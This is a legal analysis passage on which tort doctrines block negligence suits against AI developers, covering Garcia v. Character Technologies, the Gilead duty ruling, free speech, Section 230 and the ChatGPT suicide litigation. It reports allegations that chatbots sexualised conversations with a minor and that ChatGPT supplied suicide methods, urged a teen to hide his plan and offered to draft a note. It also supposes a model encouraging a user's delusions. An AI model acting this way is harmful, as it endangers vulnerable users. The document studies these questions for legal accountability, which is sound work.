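# Which tort doctrines block negligence suits against developers of general-purpose AI models?

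## What a negligence suit must prove and where it can be stopped

Tort law lets an injured person sue for compensation without having had a contract with the party at fault. Negligence is the part of tort law that makes people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have built up mostly case by case and which covers new technologies by default. Negligence law therefore already applies to a company that trains a general-purpose AI model (one trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT), even without a statute about AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

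No single doctrine blocks every negligence suit against developers, but several block some of them. Which one matters depends on who was hurt, what they lost, and whose act came between the model and the harm. A user with a broken arm has a fairly ordinary claim, while a company that lost only money usually has a weak one. If a criminal used a model to help attack someone, the outcome of the victim's suit may well depend on which state's law applies.

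### The elements in one example

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat service on a developer's model. A customer asks whether she can take two tablets of a sedating allergy medicine before driving to work, and the model answers that she can. She falls asleep at the wheel, breaks her arm and hits a cyclist. A real lawsuit makes a similar claim. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

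To win against the developer, the customer or the cyclist must prove five things, each to a likelihood of more than 50 percent:

- Duty of care: the law obliged the developer to take reasonable care towards people in the claimant's position.
- Breach: the developer fell short of that care, say by never testing how the model answers questions about doses.
- Factual cause: the crash would not have happened without that failure. If proper testing would have missed the error, or if the customer would have taken the tablets whatever the model answered, the claim fails here.
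- Proximate cause: the crash is the kind of harm whose risk made the failure careless. A drowsy driver fits easily. A lightning strike on the customer's way to buy more tablets would not.
- Legally recognised harm: broken bones and a wrecked car count. Lost profits with no injury behind them usually do not.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects factual cause to be easy to prove in many AI cases, since nobody will doubt, for example, that a self-driving system steered the car into the barrier. Proof is harder when the developer argues that no further safety measure would have prevented the injury. Chatbot cases seem closer to this harder kind, because a person reads the answer and then decides what to do.

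### Who decides, and when

The developer's earliest chance to end the suit is a motion to dismiss, which California state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. If they would, the suit moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. This is usually when a claimant first sees a developer's test results and internal messages. The developer can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

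The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, as Smith (2023) explains in a study of Iowa law. The jury decides breach wherever "reasonable minds can differ" about whether the conduct was careless, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American tort law (quoted in Steenson, 2023). The jury usually decides factual and proximate cause too, although a judge can decide them when no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. For harm, the judge decides which kinds of loss count, and the jury decides whether the claimant suffered them and how much they are worth.

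A court can therefore rule on duty before discovery, when nobody outside the company has examined what the developer did. Choi explains that a court that finds no duty puts every claim of that type beyond the reach of negligence law. If the ruling comes from a state's highest court, every trial judge in the state must follow it, however strong the evidence of carelessness. By contrast, after a jury finds that a developer took reasonable care, another claimant can present similar evidence to a different jury and win.

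A ruling that a defendant owed no duty can end thousands of suits at once, as the California Supreme Court's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026) shows. Patients alleged that the drug company Gilead had held back a safer HIV medicine to protect its profits on an older one, which they conceded was not defective. Gilead sought summary judgment and lost on the negligence claim in both lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed in August 2026. It held that a drug maker owes users of a nondefective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to bring out an alternative that has not yet gone through large-scale human trials. The early evidence for the newer drug came from a two-week trial with 30 subjects, and the majority reasoned that no manufacturer could know at that stage which drug was safer. The majority declined to weigh Gilead's alleged motive because duty concerns a whole category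 of conduct, while one company's internal deliberations matter only to breach, which a jury never reaches if there is no duty. The ruling eliminated nearly 23,000 consolidated cases, according to *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory* (2026), the law firm Orrick's celebration of the win, whereas a jury verdict for Gilead in one of them would have left the others to proceed.

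For AI developers, the holding probably matters less than the majority's "substantial doubt" that a drug maker owes any general duty of care in its development decisions beyond keeping its products free from defects. If California courts treat models as products, a developer could argue that a claimant must prove a defect even when suing in negligence. That argument, if accepted, would hurt claimants who say that a model worked as designed but that the developer was careless in supplying it to a dangerous customer. This question remains open. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, by a law firm that filed a brief on Gilead's side, reports that five justices supported the reasoning and concludes that the decision leaves the question unresolved for other industries.

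### The general duty, and its limits

Most suits over physical injury should not fail on duty. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a torts casebook, quotes the Restatement's default rule that a person whose conduct creates risks to others ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid causing them physical harm. California's Civil Code has a similar rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues apply the duty to AI developers and extend it to property damage. A developer owes the duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so it covers the cyclist, who never used the model, as well as the customer.

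The default duty applies to risks that the defendant created. There is generally no duty to protect another person from a third party's act without a special relationship, such as custody. If a user commits a crime with a model's help, the claimant will argue that the developer created the risk by releasing the model, while the developer will argue that it only failed to stop somebody else. OpenAI has argued along these lines in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, denying that it had any duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

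Even a defendant who created a foreseeable risk may not owe a duty of care. In the California Supreme Court's *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023), a construction company had allegedly moved workers who might have been exposed to COVID-19 onto a new site, in violation of a county health order. An employee caught the virus there and infected his wife. The court agreed that the company's conduct had created the risk and that infection at home was foreseeable, but it made an exception to the duty on policy grounds. A developer could seek a similar exception, for instance by arguing that liability to everyone a widely used model might affect would have no limit. California courts make such exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them.

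States also disagree about whether foreseeability is part of duty. Smith reports that Iowa has presumed a duty since 2009 and told judges to leave foreseeability out of the duty analysis. Other states keep it in, and Steenson notes that some have rejected the Restatement's approach outright. A California judge can end a suit against a developer by finding that a whole class of harm was unforeseeable, while in Iowa that question is normally left to the jury.

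Duties to avoid causing financial or emotional harm are much narrower. The injured cyclist can recover lost wages because they follow from his broken bones. If his employer loses a contract while he is in hospital, the employer has suffered pure economic loss, and courts often dismiss such claims. Claims for emotional distress alone often fail too, unless the distress comes with a physical impact or physical symptoms. Choi observes that courts have relaxed this requirement somewhat. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that foreseeably engages in sexualised conversation with a child and causes severe distress. Unless judges developed the law further, the developer would have had no duty to prevent it.

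### How much care is enough

Where there is a duty, the argument moves to breach. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists what goes into the judgment: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. The American judge Learned Hand turned that weighing into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is careless when

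B < P × L.

Suppose testing the model's answers about drug doses would cost $50,000, and without the test there is a 1 in 100 chance of a crash causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm, P × L, is then $100,000, which is more than the test costs, so skipping it is careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L is only $10,000, and the developer may skip the test. Both calculations assume that the test would remove the whole risk. A test that removed only 40 percent of the $100,000 risk would prevent $40,000 in expected harm, which is less than its $50,000 cost.

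The burden of taking a precaution can be non-monetary. A model that refused every question about medicines would have prevented the crash, but it would also have denied other customers correct and useful answers. Ramakrishnan considers it a strength of negligence that courts can weigh such wider benefits.

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and for most harms from AI models nobody has a good figure for P. Much therefore depends on how a developer's precautions compare with those of other developers. According to Choi, following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions, but a developer need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Choi also suggests that the standard for doctors may fit AI better while methods are still changing fast. Under that standard, a doctor who follows an accepted minority school of practice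 has taken due care. Applying it to AI developers would make breach harder to prove, except against plainly bad practice.

### The chain from developer to bystander

Several parties are often involved when a model's output leads to an injury. The developer trains the model. A deployer, here the pharmacy chain, builds it into a service, perhaps adding standing instructions or training it further on its own data. A user types the question, and a bystander such as the cyclist may be injured as a result. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Each additional party gives the claimant another possible defendant and the developer another party to blame. Blaming the model itself is less promising for the developer. Choi argues that a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible, even if it could not foresee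 exactly what the system would do.

How a developer can be careless also depends on how it makes the model available. With hosted access, users and deployers reach the model over the internet, and the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The developer can watch for suspicious use, check ages, suspend accounts and correct faults after release, and a claimant can accuse it of neglecting any of these precautions.

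With open weights, anyone can download the model, copy it and train its safeguards away, and the developer cannot take it back. The claimant must then show that the developer was careless in testing the model or in deciding to release it. Choi thinks the developer also has a stronger argument on proximate cause if a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. As a middle course, some developers give trusted users access first, which lets them find problems before the public does.

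When a developer uses its own model internally, no customer is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners have no contract with the developer, but the general duty still covers the damage to their property.

### Strict liability and products liability

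Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so if the developer had tested its model as well as anyone could, the cyclist would lose in negligence but might still win under a strict rule. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) defines these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list. Products liability depends on whether a product was defective in its design, manufacture or warnings. Some of its rules are strict, but most now resemble negligence. It applies only to products, and whether a model is one was contested in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a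 suit over a chatbot. Negligence can cover harm from internal use, stolen weights and many open releases. Ramakrishnan points out that products liability will miss these harms even if models are products, because no commercial sale or distribution took place.

### The obstacles by element and claimant

| Obstacle | Element it attacks | Who usually decides | Claimants it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
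| Exception to the duty on policy grounds | Duty | Judge | Everyone in the category, whatever the evidence |
| No general duty to protect people from third parties | Duty | Judge | Victims of a user's crime |
| Economic loss rule | Duty and recognised harm | Judge | Businesses and individuals who lost only money |
| Limits on claims for emotional harm | Duty and recognised harm | Judge | Users in distress without physical injury |
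| Need to prove a product defect, if courts extend it to models | Duty and breach | Judge sets the rule, jury applies it | People harmed by a model that worked as designed |
| Too little evidence of carelessness | Breach | Jury | All claimants, above all before discovery |
| Argument that a safeguard would have changed nothing | Factual cause | Jury | Users who acted on an answer, and victims of determined misuse |
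| The user's own act, such as suicide | Proximate cause | Jury, sometimes judge | Users and their families |
| A third party's crime, or its changes to the model | Proximate cause | Jury, sometimes judge | Bystanders |
| Disclaimers and terms of use | Duty, breach or the damages available | Judge, sometimes jury | Users and deployers who accepted them, seldom bystanders |

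## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a model is a product

Strict products liability would spare an injured person from proving that a developer was careless, but it applies only to products. Developers have therefore argued that their chatbots are services, ideas, or speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Ramakrishnan calls the first major tort suit over chatbots of this kind, tested all three arguments. If the judge had decided that the chatbot was not a product, the claimant would have lost her strict liability claims but not her negligence claim, because negligence depends on how the defendant behaved and does not require a product.

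### The suit and how it ended

Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters simulated by a language model. According to her complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew to his bedroom and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

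Garcia's main defendant was Character Technologies, which had both developed the model and deployed it in the app. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped represent her, the complaint alleges that the defendants recklessly designed a psychologically exploitative product and marketed it to children. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and their former employer, Google, where they had worked on a conversational model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

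In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was directed at Garcia's son, Sewell, when she was not present. The claims for strict products liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment went forward. Conway left open whether her court had jurisdiction over the founders.

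The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order. It remains one trial judge's view of Florida law, based on unproven allegations, and other judges may disagree. The order may still have encouraged more suits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that it would, but warned that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope. Garcia's law firms had already filed a similar complaint in Texas over two other minors, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*.

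### Why product status is disputed

Florida's Supreme Court adopted strict products liability in 1976, following an earlier Restatement that gave examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but did not define the term. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible personal property. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

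A chatbot is not tangible, so a claimant has to argue that it is similar enough to tangible goods to count as a product. Character Technologies designed one app, put it in the app stores and distributed it to millions of people, much as a manufacturer distributes goods. But a hosted model looks more like a service because it runs on the company's own computers, the company can change it at any time, and each user gets different answers. Garcia argued that the app had aspects of both.

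Courts have also long refused to treat ideas as products. The best-known case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1991. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that strict liability covered the book as a physical object but not the information in it. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them like instruments. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product.

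*Winter* threatens negligence claims as well as product liability claims. The court rejected the negligence claim because the publisher, Putnam, had no duty to check whether the book was accurate. A developer whose model gives false information about mushrooms could argue that it has no duty to check the model's answers either. The comparison seems weak to me because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, whereas a developer trains the model that produces the answers.

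Later courts applied the same idea to entertainment. Conway cites cases that rejected product claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing, over *Dungeons & Dragons* literature, and over films and games that had allegedly influenced a school shooter. Courts disagree more about apps. A California trial judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed product claims over particular functions of social media platforms to proceed. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida trial court held that the app was a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about Lyft's app in 2025.

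### The app's design and the ideas in it

Conway followed the approach of the Lyft case and separated Garcia's allegations about content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide, from those about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The conversations may ultimately have harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

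The same distinction would affect how the customer in the pharmacy example should plead her case. She could make two complaints about the same answer. If she complains only that the chatbot gave her false information about a sedating medicine, her claim resembles *Winter*. Her claim is stronger if she complains that the service had no check on questions about doses and no way to pass them to a pharmacist.

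The two categories are hard to separate in a language model because much of its design shows up only in the words it produces. Garcia complained that characters wrote "Uhm" and insisted they were real people. Conway classed human mannerisms as design, although users encounter them as text. If a trained tendency to produce a certain kind of text is a design feature, a claimant can describe almost any harmful answer as a design defect, and the rule about ideas would exclude few claims. To protect that rule, a court could accept claims about age checks and reject those about what the model tends to write. Conway did not have to decide whether to draw that line, because Garcia had alleged many defects of both kinds.

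The order also concerns an app and does not decide whether the underlying model would be a product by itself. That matters little when one company makes both, but a developer that only supplies its model to other businesses could argue that its case is different. The closest guidance in *Garcia* for such a developer is the ruling on Google.

### Google as a component supplier

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Garcia replied that it had supplied a component, like a company that makes brakes for somebody else's car. Under the rule Conway applied, which comes from section 5 of the same Restatement, a component supplier is liable in either of two situations:

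- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in building the component into the finished product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Conway first explained that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made publicly available. She compared this with a case in which a brand-name drug company did not become a supplier when a generic drug maker copied its label.

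Garcia alleged more than this, claiming that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised computing Google provided. Conway found these allegations sufficient. She contrasted them with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

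Conway also let an aiding-and-abetting claim proceed against Google. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessness is not enough. She thought Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

Under this reasoning, publishing a method looks fairly safe for other developers. A developer is more exposed if it helps a deployer fit a model into a particular app, or if the model itself is defective. Releasing open weights falls in between. Anyone can download them, as anyone can read a paper, but a company that builds them into its app has used the developer's actual model and not just a similar idea. I expect courts to see the weights as a component, though *Garcia* does not settle the point.

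### What remains if the model is not a product

Conway's reasoning on negligence did not depend on whether the app was a product. The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia conceded that they had never had physical custody or control of him, but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for this.

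Garcia succeeded on the broader ground that Florida law imposes a duty whenever an activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harming others and the defendant can control that risk. Conway held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. Garcia would also have had to prove that the app caused her son's death, a separate problem that the suits over ChatGPT raise more fully.

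In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a California trial judge held that social media platforms were not products under state law but allowed negligence claims against the companies to proceed, as Ramakrishnan notes.

A claimant who cannot sue in strict liability can still be at a disadvantage. The difference is clearest in California, where Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero set out the rules in a separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's Gilead decision. In strict liability, for most products, a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury wins unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. If the evidence about a chatbot's safety is evenly balanced, the claimant should therefore win in strict liability but lose in negligence.

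Strict liability also applies to retailers and other businesses in the chain of distribution, which matters if the developer is bankrupt or hard to sue. An injured person with good evidence of a developer's carelessness may not need strict liability. People without such evidence lose the most if courts decide that models are not products.

### Can a maker be negligent if its product has no defect?

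Claimants who establish that a model is a product may then have to prove that it was defective. In the Gilead case, which concerned a drug maker's delay in bringing out a safer medicine, the California Supreme Court left open whether a claimant must always prove a defect. The separate opinions suggest how the court might decide.

Guerrero would have immediately decided it in the manufacturers' favour. She argued that manufacturers historically owed no duty to people who had not bought from them directly. Courts removed that barrier by developing products liability, but in her account they always required the claimant to prove a defect. Letting a claimant rely on the general duty of care would make this requirement pointless, since anyone who could not prove a defect would call the manufacturer unreasonable instead.

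Justice Leondra Kruger, joined by two other justices, agreed that existing precedent limits negligence claims to defective products, but was willing to assume that some exception might exist. Four of the seven justices therefore read the precedents in the manufacturers' favour. One of the four was sitting temporarily, so the majority may not hold in the next case.

Justice Kelli Evans, who dissented, thought drug makers should owe the same duty of reasonable care as everyone else. She stressed that recognising a duty does not decide whether the company breached it. The main precedent on her side is *Mexicali Rose* (1992), which allowed a customer to sue a restaurant for negligence over a chicken bone in an enchilada, even though a natural bone did not make the food defective. The majority answered that this ruling applied only to restaurants. Pennsylvania's highest court has described a manufacturer's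 duty more broadly. In the passages Ramakrishnan quotes from *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the duty ranges from giving a warning to keeping a drug off the market.

I doubt that a defect requirement would change much in most suits against AI developers. "Defect" covers careless design and inadequate warnings as well as manufacturing errors, and a claimant can usually describe missing safeguards in those terms. Garcia already framed her allegations about age checks and human mannerisms this way.

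The requirement would matter more to a claimant who objects to the developer's choice of customers. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), victims of a mass shooting argued that a gun maker had been careless in selling a particular weapon to the general public. The California Supreme Court treated this as a products liability claim in substance, and a state statute then in force barred it. A developer accused of giving a dangerous customer access to a capable model could similarly argue that the suit is really about its product. The claimant could reply that the developer of a hosted model keeps deciding whom to serve, and that ignoring warning signs on a user's account is careless whether or not the model is defective.

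A claim that a developer should have replaced an old model sooner would most closely resemble Gilead. The majority worried that juries would second-guess research priorities, and gave the example of a carmaker sued for not introducing automatic emergency braking earlier, though it did not decide such cases. That worry applies to AI companies too, but the majority's other reasons fit AI less well. A drug maker needs federal approval, and the court put the median cost of a late-stage trial at $19 million. An AI developer can often test a replacement far more quickly, and can sometimes fix a known fault without replacing the model.

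In California, a developer that argues its chatbot is a service avoids strict liability but weakens its argument that a negligence claimant must prove a defect. A claimant who argues that the chatbot is a product can pursue strict liability but strengthens the developer's argument that negligence also requires proof of a defect.

| How the court classifies the chatbot | Strict liability | Negligence |
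|---|---|---|
| Product | Available if there is a defect | Available, but California may require proof of a defect |
| Service | Not available | Available under the general duty, without proof of a defect |
| Information, as in *Winter* | Not available | May fail if the court treats the developer like a publisher |

### Harm without a sale

Because products liability covers only products that somebody sells or distributes, Ramakrishnan argues that it could never replace negligence for AI developers.

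In the simplest example, a developer guards its weights so badly that an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people. The victims have no products liability claim, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything, but they may have a negligence claim. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognised that someone who holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

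The same gap appears if a model goes missing on its way to a trusted tester or a government laboratory. Ramakrishnan quotes a Vox report that OpenAI representatives took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security.

Internal use raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that sells other chatbots but keeps one model to itself, using it as a sales agent on online message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. Although the developer wasn't selling this model, negligence law would still require it to take reasonable care in how it used the model.

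The free release of open weights is harder to classify. The Restatement counts some businesses as distributors even though they charge nothing, including those that give a product away to promote other commercial activity. A company that releases a model free to attract customers for its paid services might therefore qualify. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer with no commercial motive almost certainly would not. Two people harmed by equally careless releases could then have different claims because the developers had different business plans.

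Courts could stretch the meaning of "distribution" to cover these cases, but strict liability normally covers everyone in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan warns that if a free release counts, a hobbyist who downloads the model and puts it in a free app might be strictly liable too. Courts could make an exception for hobbyists, but each exception would make the law less predictable.

### Should products liability be the main route?

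Catherine Sharkey, a torts scholar, is probably the leading advocate of products liability for AI. Her *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that this approach is promising because it focuses on defects in the AI products themselves. A claimant can then examine how the system performs and has less need to reconstruct what happened inside the company. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey uses medical products as a model. They face both federal regulation and lawsuits, and each can inform the other.

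Abraham and Sharkey later defend a more limited position in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026). They think design-defect rules can handle many cases in which nobody can explain why an AI system did what it did, because those rules judge the design by an objective standard. But they make the same point about negligence, which judges conduct by an objective standard of reasonableness. They reject classifying all AI as a product or all of it as a service. In their view, different uses and types of harm call for different rules, and the hard part will be getting courts to apply several rules to what looks like one technology.

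Ramakrishnan agrees that opacity is a smaller obstacle than many people assume, but uses the point to defend negligence. A court can examine a developer's policies, its release decisions and its system's overall safety record without understanding the model's inner workings, just as it can judge whether an employee was careless without understanding the employee's brain. If that is right, one of the main advantages of products liability over negligence shrinks.

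Claimants can usually learn about a company's policies and release decisions only through discovery, whereas anyone can test a public chatbot. But a claimant who shows that a chatbot gives bad answers may still need an expert to explain what a safer design would have been and why it would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan is open to strict liability for a few egregious kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging a user's clearly psychotic delusions, and separately proposes a way to make carelessness easier to prove.

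I think keeping both routes is better than choosing one, because products liability fits the case of a consumer injured by a widely sold app but doesn't help the victims of a theft or an internal accident.

### Free speech as a defence to every claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a court's award of damages can count as a restriction. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive, and that this barred all of Garcia's claims. Unlike the argument about products, this one could also have defeated the negligence claim.

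Conway accepted that a company may defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company also had to show that the output was speech, and she was not prepared to hold that it was at this stage of the case. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that they had not explained how its output was similar, or why words put together by a language model are speech.

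Conway relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out the company's expressive choice. Barrett asked whether the same is true when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second situation.

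*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE, reports the company's argument that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The page calls Conway's analysis cursory, and I think the criticism has some force. Barrett asked whether a company had expressed anything by moderating posts, whereas Character Technologies relied on the rights of its readers, who might have an interest in receiving a text even if no person chose its words. An appeals court could have taken that argument more seriously. FIRE points out, however, that defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, and the settlement ended the matter.

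Conway declined to decide, on the arguments before her, whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, so another developer can raise the question again with a better explanation. Even if that developer succeeds, a court might dismiss claims about the conversations but allow one about missing age checks, because it concerns access to the app more than anything the model wrote.

### Section 230 and who created the words

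Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the user but not the network. Like the First Amendment, Section 230 can defeat both negligence and strict liability claims. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

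In the federal litigation over social media addiction among young people, social media companies argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment together barred all the claims. The 2023 *Order granting and denying in part* dismissed only some of them. The judge assessed the platforms' features one by one, allowing claims over weak age checks and parental controls but finding that Section 230 blocked those over algorithms that recommended other users' posts.

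An AI developer has a weaker argument under Section 230 because its model composes the answer. The statute does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text might fall outside the protection for this reason. The defence should be stronger when a chatbot merely repeats a web page it has found.

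Character.AI lets users name and describe their own characters, so a developer might also argue that the user supplied the harmful content. Garcia anticipated this argument by alleging in the complaint that such characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A developer also cannot easily combine a free speech defence with one under Section 230. The more it presents an answer as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that the words came from someone else.

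## The ChatGPT suicide cases and whether the user's own act breaks causation

A claimant who gets past the arguments about products, free speech and Section 230 must still prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. This is hardest to prove when the user's own act directly caused the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Many of the California suits against OpenAI concern suicides, and under this rule the company could escape liability even if a jury found it careless.

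### The Raine family's allegations and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They claim strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death. No court has yet tested their allegations.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his anxiety by late autumn. His use allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him not to let his family see signs of his plan, told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to draft a suicide note. Fortune (2025) reports from the suit that Adam mentioned suicide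 213 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

The parents blame specific decisions by OpenAI. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching the GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly replaced that refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. The suit also alleges that OpenAI already had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

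OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also said he had risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and had told the chatbot about them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the parents had quoted selectively from the chats and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them under seal, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

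### The coordinated proceeding

In February 2026, a judge coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination puts similar suits from different California courts before one judge, who can decide shared legal questions once, though each claimant keeps a separate case. OpenAI supported the request for coordination and the Raines opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also halted all challenges to the complaints until a permanent judge took over.

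At a July hearing, lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, to expect the roughly two dozen suits to grow to at least 50, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August he appointed the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The count had reached 33 by the start of December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No demurrer ruling, trial date or settlement had been reported by then.

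A federal judge may reach the causation question before the state courts do. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. A separate suit in California state court concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to make the estate's suit wait for the state courts (Daily Journal, 2026). His order did not address whether ChatGPT caused the suicide.

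### The traditional rule and its exceptions

The traditional rule assumes that a person who understands what death means and chooses it is the legal cause of it. Someone else may have been careless earlier, and the death might not have happened without that carelessness, but the later choice takes over as the cause. California courts have allowed several exceptions:

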